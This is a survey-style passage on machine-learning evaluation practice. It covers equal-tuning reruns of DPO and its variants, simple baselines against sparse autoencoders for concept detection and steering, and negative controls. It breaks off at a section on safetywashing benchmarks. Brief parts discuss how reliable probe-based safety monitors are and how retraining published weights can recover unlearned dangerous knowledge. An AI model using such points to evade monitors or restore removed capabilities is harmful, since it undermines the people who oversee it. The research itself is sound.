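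DPO is a good example of a method that was derived from an older one but is still new. Its objective came from RLHF, its preference model dates from 1952, and Rafailov and colleagues credit earlier work for the formula for the optimal policy. Comparing only these parts would miss the new step, which was to rearrange that formula and substitute it into the preference model so that *Z* cancelled. This removed the separate reward model and the sampling during training. In the original experiments, on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the usual form of RLHF. Two years later, Swamy and colleagues gave DPO's "practical ubiquity" as a reason for using it in their tests, in which online training beat it.

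## Comparing preference-training methods under equal tuning

The proofs about DPO and related methods don't establish how much they differ on a real model with limited data. To measure this, researchers rerun the methods on the same models and data and tune each one. In the largest reruns of 2025 and 2026, few variants reliably beat DPO.

### How unequal tuning creates false progress

Suppose a team compares its new method with DPO. It tries twenty settings for the new method and reports the best result, but runs DPO once, with settings copied from an older paper. Suppose also that the methods are equally good, with runs of each winning 50% of comparisons on average and a standard deviation of 2 points between settings. The best of the twenty runs will average about 53.7%, so the team will report, on average, a gain of nearly 4 points that does not exist. The new method will come out ahead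 20 times in 21, because each of the 21 runs is equally likely to be the best and only one used DPO.

Trying twenty settings for DPO as well would remove the average gap. The team should also choose settings on one set of prompts and report results on another, since part of the 53.7% may be luck on the prompts used to choose the settings.

A preference-training method's results can depend heavily on its settings. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) tried 16 DPO configurations on an agent that handles customer requests. One improved the agent's results on airline, retail and banking tasks, while another cut its banking score to 0.01. A team that tried only one of these two could have concluded that DPO works well or that it ruins the model, depending on which one it tried.

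Equal tuning could mean giving each method the same number of runs or trying the same number of values for each setting. KTO, which learns from answers individually labelled good or bad, has three settings of its own, according to *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026), while DPO has only β. Testing every combination of six values per setting would take 216 runs for KTO and 6 for DPO. Giving both methods six runs would leave most of KTO's combinations untested. The size of the tuning budget can also affect the ranking. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026), the optimiser Muon gained much more from separate tuning for each task than the older NAdamW did.

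Researchers in other areas of machine learning found similar problems earlier. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, notes that Lucic and colleagues retested generative adversarial networks, a family of image generators, in 2018 and found that most variants did not significantly outperform the original. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Choi and colleagues, which found that much of the gain reported for optimisers came from poorly tuned baselines. Its own tests mostly showed the same pattern, but the new optimisers Muon and MARS-M kept a clear lead over tuned AdamW on one task in four.

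### Putting eight methods on the same footing

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough rerun of preference-training methods. It compares eight direct alignment algorithms, which all score each answer and train the model to favour those with high scores. DPO, IPO, NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero base the score on log(π/π₀), the log-ratio in the DPO loss. SimPO drops the reference policy, uses the average log-probability per token, and requires the preferred answer to lead by a margin, γ. ORPO and ASFT use the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the answer's probability adjusted for length.

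ORPO and ASFT were the hardest methods to compare because, as published, they combine supervised fine-tuning and preference training in a single stage and have no β. Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the supervised part into a separate first stage, as in DPO, and multiplied the log-odds by a new β. Setting β to 1 restores the original preference term.

They also found that ASFT's preference term is an old loss. It is

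−log σ(log-odds of *w*) − log σ(−log-odds of *l*),

where *w* is the preferred answer and *l* the rejected one. Since σ turns log-odds back into a probability, this equals −log *p*(*w*) − log(1 − *p*(*l*)), which is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no classification. The odds cancel out, so at β = 1 this part of ASFT meets the strictest grade of equivalence.

Adding the separate stage and tuning β both improved results. With Llama 3.1 8B trained only on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 preference pairs, the separate stage raised ORPO's score on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 14.8% to 24.1% and ASFT's from 14.5% to 16.4%. DPO scored 23.4%. On a summarisation task, tuning β added 7 points to ORPO's win rate and 43 points to ASFT's, far more than the differences that remained between methods.

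These changes also limit the conclusion. ORPO was attractive because it needed no separate supervised stage, but in that form it did much worse than DPO, even with tuned settings. The version that matches DPO is one that Gorbatovski and colleagues modified to be more like DPO.

The main comparison used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Mistral 7B, each trained on 208,000 UltraChat conversations and then on the UltraFeedback pairs. A language model judged their answers on AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard. Further experiments trained the 3B model to summarise Reddit posts, and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems, whose answers can be scored without a judge. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days.

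They planned to test at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method, but the grids differed in size. On the 8B model, SimPO had seven combinations, DPO and IPO had 18 each, and NCA had 36.

### Pairwise and pointwise ranking

The methods also differ in how they use the scores. Suppose the model currently gives the preferred answer a score of 4 and the rejected answer a score of 1. A pairwise method looks only at the difference:

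−log σ(4 − 1) = 0.05

The loss is small because the preferred answer is well ahead. A pointwise method judges each answer separately, and wants the preferred answer's score to be high and the rejected answer's to be low:

−log σ(4) − log σ(−1) = 0.02 + 1.31 = 1.33

Lowering both scores by 2.5, to 1.5 and −1.5, leaves the pairwise loss unchanged but reduces the pointwise loss to 0.40. Pointwise training therefore moves both scores even though the answers were already in the right order.

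DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise. Gorbatovski and colleagues class the other four as pointwise, although Cal-DPO combines both approaches by adding a target for each score to a pairwise term. The table gives results in per cent for the 8B model, and for the 14B model in mathematics.

| Method | Ranking | AlpacaEval 2, best run | AlpacaEval 2, mean of best three | ArenaHard | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
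| DPO | Pairwise | 26.8 | 26.2 | 19.0 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 28.2 | 27.1 | 19.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 27.7 | 27.0 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 28.3 | 25.7 | 20.9 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 23.2 | 22.5 | 17.3 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 23.2 | 22.5 | 15.1 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 23.2 | 22.8 | 15.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 20.8 | 20.3 | 13.5 | 30.8 |

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that, after tuning, every method does about as well as DPO or worse, and that the type of ranking (pairwise or pointwise) matters more than the type of score. In every column, the weakest pairwise method beats the strongest pointwise one. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, so the four pairwise methods would take the top four places by chance once in 70 times.

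The order within the pairwise group is much less certain. ORPO has the best single run on AlpacaEval 2 but the lowest average over its three best runs, so its first place depends on one favourable setting.

The pointwise methods had at least 24 combinations each, more than DPO, IPO or SimPO, so the unequal grid sizes do not explain the gap between the groups. The range of learning rates is a bigger concern. On the 8B model, APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO did best at the lowest rate tested, so a lower one might have helped them. DPO and IPO did best at the highest, so they might also have improved with a higher one.

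The best evidence for the effect of ranking comes from comparing pairwise and pointwise methods that use the same score. ORPO (pairwise) and ASFT (pointwise) both use log-odds, and ORPO does 7 points better on AlpacaEval 2. Gorbatovski and colleagues also built pairwise and pointwise versions of two other scores and tested them on mathematics with the 14B model. With the score from AlphaPO, another DPO variant, the pairwise version reached 31.6% and the pointwise version 29.2%. With a score based on forward KL divergence, the pairwise version reached 28.4% and the pointwise version 27.5%.

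The forward-KL method is pairwise, but it did worse than every pointwise method in the table and trailed DPO by more than 4 points. This also weakens the claim that the score is secondary. Pairwise ranking matters more than the choice between log-ratios and log-odds, but a poor score can outweigh its benefit.

The gap also depends on the task. In summarisation, seven methods won between 90% and 93% of comparisons, and the pointwise APO-Zero came first. The 3B model trained on UltraFeedback also showed no consistent gap. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that a model has limited capacity, and that pointwise training uses some of it to raise or lower scores for whole prompts. In their explanation, the model has spare capacity on easy tasks and too little to begin these shifts on very hard ones, so the gap appears only on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

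They tested this with tiny networks on artificial data, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. When some prompts had higher scores for both answers, pairwise training was clearly more accurate in networks with three hidden units, but the methods' accuracy converged in networks with more than four. Without that bias, the methods were equally accurate at every size. This supports the explanation, though the comparison between a network with three hidden units and a language model with 8 billion parameters is only an analogy.

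### Other reruns and surviving advantages

Li used DPO and 19 variants to train a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, running each method five times, and tested the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. No variant was significantly better than DPO after a correction for multiple comparisons. Li concludes that changing the loss function makes a difference of about 1 point, but ORPO's measured lead was 4.1 points. DPO's results had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so with five runs each, a variant would have needed a lead of roughly 6 points to be significant. The experiment therefore cannot establish that the methods perform equally well. The five runs of each method may not all have been independent either, because 12 of the 20 methods ended training with identical losses in all five runs.

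Li also used default settings instead of tuning each method. With β at 0.1, SimPO came last, 11.5 points behind DPO. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the best β for SimPO was 20, the highest value they tried. Poor settings may therefore explain part of the deficit, but model size also mattered. With β still at 0.1, SimPO came first on a 7B model, scoring 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%. Li attributes much of this reversal to formatting, because the test counted only answers in the required format and the 7B model trained with SimPO followed that format unusually well.

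A form of GRPO had the clearest advantage in Li's experiments, scoring 58.0% on the 1.5B model compared with 49.1% for DPO. Li takes this as partly contradicting Wu and colleagues' argument that GRPO is in effect online DPO. But Li trained DPO offline, so the result may only reflect the known advantage of online over offline training.

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms on a model with 2 billion parameters and tuned them more evenly, trying three values for each of three settings in more than 3,500 runs altogether. The leaders included DPO, IPO, GRPO, training on the best of several sampled answers, and REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. PPO, an early standard for RLHF, was not among them.

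This result seems to conflict with two 2024 studies cited in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which found that carefully tuned PPO could match or beat DPO on difficult tasks. The results may differ because Spangher and colleagues ran DPO online, which removed PPO's advantage of learning from newly generated answers. Their ranking is also approximate, because it relied partly on 200 prompts and a judge that was right about 70% of the time.

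A few variants kept an advantage under equal tuning. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned the methods on Mistral 7B, SimPO came first on ArenaHard with 22.3%, compared with 15.9% for IPO, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. But IPO came first on AlpacaEval 2 with the same model, so SimPO's lead was specific to one benchmark.

Developers of new variants report larger gains, and their tables often show older variants failing to beat DPO. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) compares methods on MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10. The paper's two new methods scored 9.10 and 9.18, above DPO's average of 9.05, but none of the seven earlier variants beat DPO. The new methods may be better, but unequal tuning would produce the same table.

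MaPPO, an add-on for DPO and similar methods, has somewhat better evidence. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports that adding MaPPO improved DPO and four variants on most measures without retuning. Using each method as its own baseline makes the comparison fairer, but a team with no stake in MaPPO still needs to rerun the experiments.

### Results outside the tested conditions

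The ranking from a rerun applies only to the conditions tested. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained models with up to 14 billion parameters on fixed sets of comparisons, and they do not extend their conclusions to online training. The ranking also depended on the amount of supervised training, and ASFT beat ORPO and SimPO when they used only 3% of the UltraChat data. In Li's experiments, the gap between the best and worst of five methods was 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.5 points on MATH, a harder set of problems.

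Two careful comparisons can also contradict each other, as the rankings of Muon did. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* ranked a version of the optimiser Schedule-Free AdamW first when one configuration had to work on every task, but *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* ranked Schedule-Free last on all four of its tasks.

For alignment, the biggest omission is safety, since AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard measure how much a judge likes a model's answers to ordinary requests. Two methods could produce models that both win 28% of comparisons, even if one model helps with 2% of dangerous requests and the other with 10%. High scores can even hide faults in ordinary conversation. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* describes models that scored well on AlpacaEval, even with its correction for length, but were "extremely yappy".

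Spangher and colleagues came closest to testing safety, using a data set in which people chose between answers for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But a single reward covered both qualities, so a method could rank higher by becoming more helpful without becoming safer.

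## Simple baselines that safety papers left out

Even when all the methods in a comparison are tuned equally, the new method can come first and still be the wrong choice if the comparison omits the strongest competitor. In interpretability research, that competitor has often been a simple one, such as a linear probe, the difference between two averages or a written instruction to the model. The best-documented case is sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which break a model's activations down into separate concepts. Interest in SAEs for language models rose sharply in late 2023, but large comparisons with simple baselines did not appear until early 2025.

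### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a network that learns to copy a language model's activations by way of a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number in the list is the value of one feature. The first half of the network, the encoder, calculates the feature values. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each value *z* by a direction *d* that belongs to that feature, and adds up the results:

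copy = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + … + a constant

Training uses the activations from a large body of text and needs no labels. In one common version, it minimises

squared error of the copy + λ × sum of the feature values,

where λ sets the price of using features. Other versions drop the penalty and keep only the largest values. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model that represents each token with 2,304 numbers. Their SAEs had 73,728 features, with a target of between 80 and 320 active at a time.

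A layer with two neurons can show what the penalty does. Suppose the layer represents "cat", "car" and "tree" as three directions 120 degrees apart. The activation for a text about cats might be 2 × cat. It also equals 3 × cat + 1 × car + 1 × tree, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. Both sums are exact, but the penalty is 2λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours the first, which uses only one concept.

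This design assumes that the model uses superposition, storing more concepts than it has neurons, and that only a few of those concepts are relevant to any one text. Anthropic researchers explained in the Transformer Circuits Thread that, under those conditions, sparsity makes it possible to work out which combination of features produced an activation. An SAE might then recover the model's own concepts, which nobody can read from single neurons.

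The features come without names. To label one, researchers usually show a language model the passages where the feature is most active and ask what they have in common. A labelled feature can serve as a detector, because its value should be high when the concept is present. Researchers can also steer the model by adding the feature's direction to the activations. Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models and used it to make a chatbot that brought the bridge into every response. Safety researchers hoped to find features for things like deception in the same way, without first collecting labelled examples.

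For some time, researchers judged sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mainly by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found relatively few cases in which an SAE had helped with a practical task, and the baselines in those cases varied in rigour.

### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built the *AxBench* benchmark to compare SAEs with other ways of detecting and steering concepts. They used two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind had trained for these models, so each concept was supposed to have its own SAE feature.

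For each concept, another language model wrote 72 texts that contained it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary answers that did not. Difference-in-means was the simplest method that used these texts. It subtracts one group's average activations from the other's to find a direction for the concept, as in the version of steering that Lambert describes. Measuring how far a new text's activations point along this direction can also show whether the text contains the concept.

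The detection test included texts that used a related word in a different sense, such as "bank" in a text about savings when the concept was river banks. Its score, AUROC, is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so random guessing gives 0.5.

In the steering test, each method had to work the concept into answers to ten everyday instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single zero makes the whole score zero, so a method can't score well by forcing the concept into gibberish. Methods with an adjustable strength could try 14 settings on five of the instructions, and only the other five counted toward the score.

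The table gives averages over both models.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tunes activations) | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning, smaller model only | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA (fine-tunes small added matrices) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
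| SAE, feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

SAEs did badly on both tasks, but for different reasons. In detection, inaccurate labels caused much of the problem. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled texts to choose the best feature for each concept, instead of using the published label, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Many SAEs evidently had a feature that detected the concept but was labelled as something else. Even then, they barely beat a classifier that counts words without using the model's internals, so the detection test was also fairly easy.

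Choosing better detectors did not improve steering. Linear probes were among the best detectors and among the worst at steering, which is a good reason to test detection and steering separately. Difference-in-means beat SAEs on about 59% of concepts, counting ties as half, but prompting beat both by a much larger margin. The result is therefore evidence against steering with fixed directions in general, and only partly against SAEs.

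The exception was ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks from the labelled texts. The paper introduced this method, so another team needs to confirm its place in the ranking.

Prompting has an advantage on this test because developers train these models to follow instructions. It is still a fair baseline for someone who wants answers about the Golden Gate Bridge. Wu and colleagues note that people can get around prompts and fine-tuning, which is one reason to want to control a model through its activations. But neither AxBench task measures whether steering is harder to get around.

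### Does choosing features with labels change the comparison?

The most direct reply came in May 2026, when Jørgensen and Hansen argued in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underrated SAEs because it relied on poor labels and unsuitable features. They replaced the machine-written labels with tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where people tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and checked how well that share predicted each tag. They then discarded rare tags, along with features that seemed to have little influence on the model's output, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

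On Gemma-2-9B, SAEs steered with these pairs came close to the score of about 0.6 that AxBench had reported for LoRA, at least for several of the Stack Exchange sites. They still trailed prompting. This is a large improvement on the 0.14 to 0.19 that SAEs had scored on the same model in AxBench, but several things had changed at once:

| | AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts tested | 500 per layer, from the SAEs' published labels | Tags that matched a feature best |
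| Source of the labels | A language model | People who wrote the posts |
| Way of steering | Adds the feature's direction | Fixes the feature's value |
| Choice of strength | 14 settings, 10 instructions | 20 settings, 20 instructions |
| LoRA score | Measured on the same concepts | Taken from AxBench |

Jørgensen and Hansen also say that, unlike AxBench, they choose a separate strength for each feature. But Wu and colleagues report doing this too, so it cannot explain the improvement.

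The change of concepts matters most, because Jørgensen and Hansen compare SAEs on easier concepts with LoRA on harder ones. Prompting also scored higher on the new tags than on the old labels, perhaps because a tag like "baseball" is easier to understand than a machine-written description of a feature. LoRA would probably have improved too, but its score comes from the old labels.

They have a partial answer. The gap between SAEs and prompting on the rating for including the concept had been wide with the published labels, but it nearly closed. Easier labels alone would have helped both methods without necessarily closing the gap. In another test that kept the published labels, the features their procedure chose steered better than randomly chosen ones, so the selection itself helped. They tuned the procedure on one layer and seven of the sites, and it also worked on a second layer and four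 other sites.

Using labels to select features changes the comparison in two ways. First, SAEs lose their main advantage of needing no labelled data. Once someone has thousands of tagged posts, the natural baselines are difference-in-means and LoRA trained on those same posts. AxBench made such a comparison, using its 144 labelled texts to choose features, and steering did not improve. Second, AxBench fixed the concepts before looking for features, while Jørgensen and Hansen chose which concepts to test by how well features matched them. Their approach is a sound way to show that SAEs contain some features that steer well, but a safety team that wants to suppress a particular behaviour has to start from that behaviour and may not find a good feature for it.

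Work on image models suggests that this will happen often. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) scored all 65,536 features of an SAE for CLIP, a model that links images to text. 39% of the features were above average in interpretability, 44% in steering, and only 19% in both. If the two qualities were unrelated, the overlap would have been 17%, so an interpretable feature was hardly more likely than any other to steer well. The SAE covered 96% of one set of 1,197 simple visual concepts, but only 55% of a set of 7,827 concepts derived from the image collection it was trained on. Kulkarni and colleagues improved the SAE by deleting weak features and adding the missing concepts with supervision, which also made it more like the supervised methods that had outperformed it.

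### Probing with and without SAEs

Kantamneni and colleagues tested detection more thoroughly, on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks such as recognising whether a headline had been on the front page or whether a name belonged to a basketball player. For each task, they trained ordinary classifiers on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, using five methods from logistic regression to small neural networks, with ten settings each. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between the two classes.

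They then asked whether SAEs would help someone who already had the ordinary methods. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data. They did this first without SAE probes among the candidates, then with them.

With plenty of data, the validation step selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. This was unsurprising because an SAE's copy of the activations loses some of their information. The loss might still be worthwhile when data are scarce, since a classifier limited to a few meaningful features has less chance to learn accidental patterns. The researchers therefore repeated the tests with as few as two training examples, with very unequal classes, and with up to half the labels wrong. SAE probes gave no overall advantage in any of these conditions.

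SAE probes also did no better on unfamiliar data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the prompts into French. The feature was detecting the English phrase, even though "mentions of living rooms" had seemed a sensible label for it.

An earlier Anthropic study had found a small advantage for SAE probes when it combined information from every token in a text by taking each feature's highest value. Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 tasks, but their baselines still used only the last token. SAE probes beat these baselines on 19.6% of the tasks, up from 2.2% when both methods used only the last token. When they added a baseline probe that learns how much weight to give each token, the share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent wins had depended on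 the baselines being limited to one token.

The Anthropic study let its baseline use all the tokens by taking the maximum of each number in the raw activations across the tokens. The baseline did poorly because a single number in the raw activations rarely represents anything, so its maximum is not very informative. Treating both methods the same way therefore put the baseline at a disadvantage.

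Kantamneni and Engels (2025) write in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a forum post about the study, that they were repeatedly "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong baseline. One reader objected that they had used the same layer for every task. If a concept has a clear feature only at some other layer, an ordinary probe can compensate by combining many weak signals, but a probe limited to a few features cannot. Someone replying in the thread agreed in principle but expected the effect to be small.

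Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result in 2025 on a problem closer to safety, detecting harmful intent in requests to a chatbot. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes on one collection of requests and tested them on others that were worded or disguised differently. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit its training data. A probe with about 20 features fit the training data but did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the unfamiliar requests. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

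In another test, they trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's copies of the activations instead of the originals. These probes could use all the information in the copies, yet they also did worse on unfamiliar requests. The SAE had therefore discarded information relevant to harmful intent, which choosing better features could not have recovered.

The DeepMind team announced that it would give fundamental research on SAEs lower priority. Smith and colleagues say the probing results alone would not have been enough to justify this decision, and that they also considered negative results from other groups and known defects in SAE features. The DeepMind work and the 113-task study are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. However, both had helped develop SAEs, so they had little reason to want the method to fail.

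### Finding concepts nobody specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, accept these results but think the tests missed what SAEs are good for. Detection and steering both start from a concept that someone has already chosen. Many other methods can act on a known concept, and a probe trained on the original activations has at least as much information as one trained on an SAE's copy of them. SAEs are more likely to be useful when the concept is unknown and has to be found, as in "What do the most-clicked headlines have in common?"

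In one of their examples, which answers that kind of question, Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on numerical representations of texts, picked the features that best predicted an outcome and had a language model describe them as hypotheses. These hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from topic models or from asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful. The study therefore included the baselines that many SAE papers lacked, though Movva also co-led the position paper. In another example, Anthropic researchers used a related method to study a model writing a rhyming couplet. A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the line that ends with that word, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and further experiments confirmed this.

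Peng and colleagues also explain why an unreliable feature does less harm in discovery than in monitoring. If a feature suggests that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks, researchers can label headlines for surprise and check whether they do, without using the feature again. In a safety monitor, every error in the feature becomes an error in the monitor.

The probing studies offer mixed evidence on whether SAEs help researchers discover problems in their data. Smith and colleagues used SAEs to find formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts, then removed those differences. This may have hurt the SAEs in the comparison, because the ordinary probes could otherwise have learned the differences and failed on new data. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed through an SAE feature that many sentences in a well-known grammar data set had the wrong label. They later found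 that logistic regression could expose the same errors, although the single SAE feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. In their forum post, they add that the SAE was much easier to use and that logistic regression might miss a pattern that was only the second or third most important.

The distinction between known and unknown concepts fits the published results well, but Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing most of them. It would be more convincing if it predicted the results of new comparisons, which would need baselines for discovering unknown concepts. For safety, the interesting test would give two groups the same amount of time to look for an unexpected fault in a model, one using an SAE and the other reading the model's answers, and compare how soon they find it.

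### Random networks as a negative control

A baseline shows whether another method does as well. A negative control checks the measurement itself by applying the method where it should find nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on language models with random weights. Such models have learned nothing, so a high interpretability score for their SAEs must reflect something other than learned concepts.

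To compute the score, a language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes an explanation of the feature. It then sees passages with some tokens highlighted and uses the explanation to judge whether the highlighting matches the feature's activity. Heap and colleagues scored 100 features from each SAE, on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. They differed more in the smallest model, where the random networks scored relatively low. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model fresh random numbers in place of every token, and the scores fell almost to chance. The explanations therefore depended on the text, but not much on whether the model had been trained.

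The results prompted a comparison with a famous brain-imaging study in which standard methods detected "activity" in a dead salmon. Commenters in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* (2025) thought the comparison went too far. A random network still receives a distinct input for each token, so an SAE can find features that respond to one word, such as "file". These are the easiest features to explain, and one commenter pointed out that all three examples from random networks in the paper's appendix were of this kind. Anthropic had run the same control on a one-layer model in 2023. Anthropic found many single-word features, along with others that made little sense, and concluded that training creates richer structure. The commenter still considered the new paper a valid contribution, since it covered many layers of larger models.

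Heap and colleagues' later version supports this explanation. It measures how widely each feature's activity is spread across tokens. In trained networks, the spread increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random networks, the features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The first version's title claimed that SAEs "can interpret randomly initialized transformers", while the later title criticises only the metrics. This narrower claim is well supported, and the critics mostly agree with it. An average interpretability score can't show that an SAE has found learned concepts, but other measurements of the same SAE can.

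Korznikov and colleagues used a different control. They kept the trained language model and restricted what the SAE could learn. In one version, the features' directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the encoder did. In a third, the directions could move, but only while their cosine similarity to the starting direction remained at least 0.8. The headline comparison was:

| Measure | Restricted SAE | Fully trained SAE |
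|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the copy (explained variance) | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts through features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

An interpretability score of 0.90 is less impressive given that a restricted SAE gets 0.87. However, the third version, which produced the best reconstructions, is not really random. A direction can have a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and 0.6 to any one direction at right angles to that starting point, which leaves plenty of room to learn in a space with 2,304 dimensions. The comparison shows that these measures have a serious fault, since they are insensitive to a large restriction, but it does not show that full training achieves almost nothing.

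Their other experiment avoids this difficulty because they knew which features the data contained. They made artificial activations from 3,200 features, some much more common than others, and trained four types of SAE to recover them. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but the best found only 43% of the features. The other three found 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. If real models are similar, an SAE is most likely to miss rare concepts, and a behaviour that a safety team worries about may well be rare in ordinary text.

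### Has the knowledge gone?

Unlearning is the attempt to remove knowledge from a trained model, for example so that it cannot help anyone make a weapon. SAEs seemed suited to this because a developer could find the features for a dangerous subject and fix their values so that the model no longer used them. Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried this in 2024 with knowledge relevant to bioweapons and found it less effective than existing unlearning methods. Kantamneni and colleagues cite the study as one of only two earlier negative results on SAEs that they knew of. Smith and colleagues see more promise in using SAEs for unlearning in image generators.

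An unlearning method should be compared with simple baselines as well as with other unlearning methods. The simplest are an instruction not to discuss the subject and a filter that blocks answers about it. Neither removes any knowledge, but both can stop a model from answering test questions. Suppose a developer tries to make a model forget the plot of a novel, and its score on multiple-choice questions with four options falls from 90% to 25%, the level of guessing. If a filter that replaces each answer about the novel with a random choice also gives 25%, we can't tell from the score whether the developer's method removed the knowledge or only kept it out of the model's answers.

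A harder test retrains the model briefly on half of the plot and then tests it on the other half. A model that has forgotten the novel should do no better than a negative control, a model that was never trained on it. If the control gets 30% and the "unlearned" model rises to 80%, most of the knowledge was still in the model. Hiding it may be enough for a company that runs the model on its own servers and can add a filter anyway. It is much less useful when the company publishes the weights, because anyone can then retrain the model. Defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, need a similar comparison with simple filters, using jailbreaks the defences' designers had not seen.

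### Why the baselines were missing

Limited resources explain some omissions. Wu and colleagues had the resources to run full fine-tuning for only 20 of their 500 concepts, and only on the smaller model. But this can't explain why SAE papers left out linear probes and difference-in-means, which take far less compute than training an SAE. Good baselines mainly take researchers' time. Kantamneni and colleagues had to design the probe that removed most of the SAEs' apparent wins. They did so after they already had a result they liked, and they admit in their post that they "really wanted SAEs to win".

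Researchers also had different goals. Someone who wants to list the concepts inside a model has no obvious reason to compare the list with a prompt, and would naturally measure the accuracy of the copy. The baseline becomes necessary when researchers offer the same work as a way to detect harmful requests or control a model's behaviour. Smith and colleagues addressed this by choosing a task they could describe without mentioning interpretability, so that any method could compete.

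Much of the early work on SAEs appeared on company websites and forums without formal peer review, so there were often no reviewers to ask for these comparisons. Where there is a review, Sörensen's complaint about optimisation research probably applies too, since a reviewer who sees a new method beat the alternatives in a table has little reason to ask what is missing from it. Weak baselines are even harder to spot than missing ones. The baseline in Anthropic's probing study used the same tokens as the SAE and combined them in the same way. To notice the weakness, a reviewer would have needed to know that this way of combining them works badly on raw activations.

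## Safety benchmarks that measure something else

A method can beat every sensible baseline and still do nothing for safety if the benchmark mainly tracks how capable a model is. Suppose an honesty benchmark consists of factual questions, and a company trains a larger model that knows more facts, raising its score from 60% to 75%. The company could report this as progress on honesty, although nobody tried to make the model more honest. Safetywashing means presenting general capability gains as safety progress, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for identifying benchmarks that make this easy.

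### The capability-correlation test

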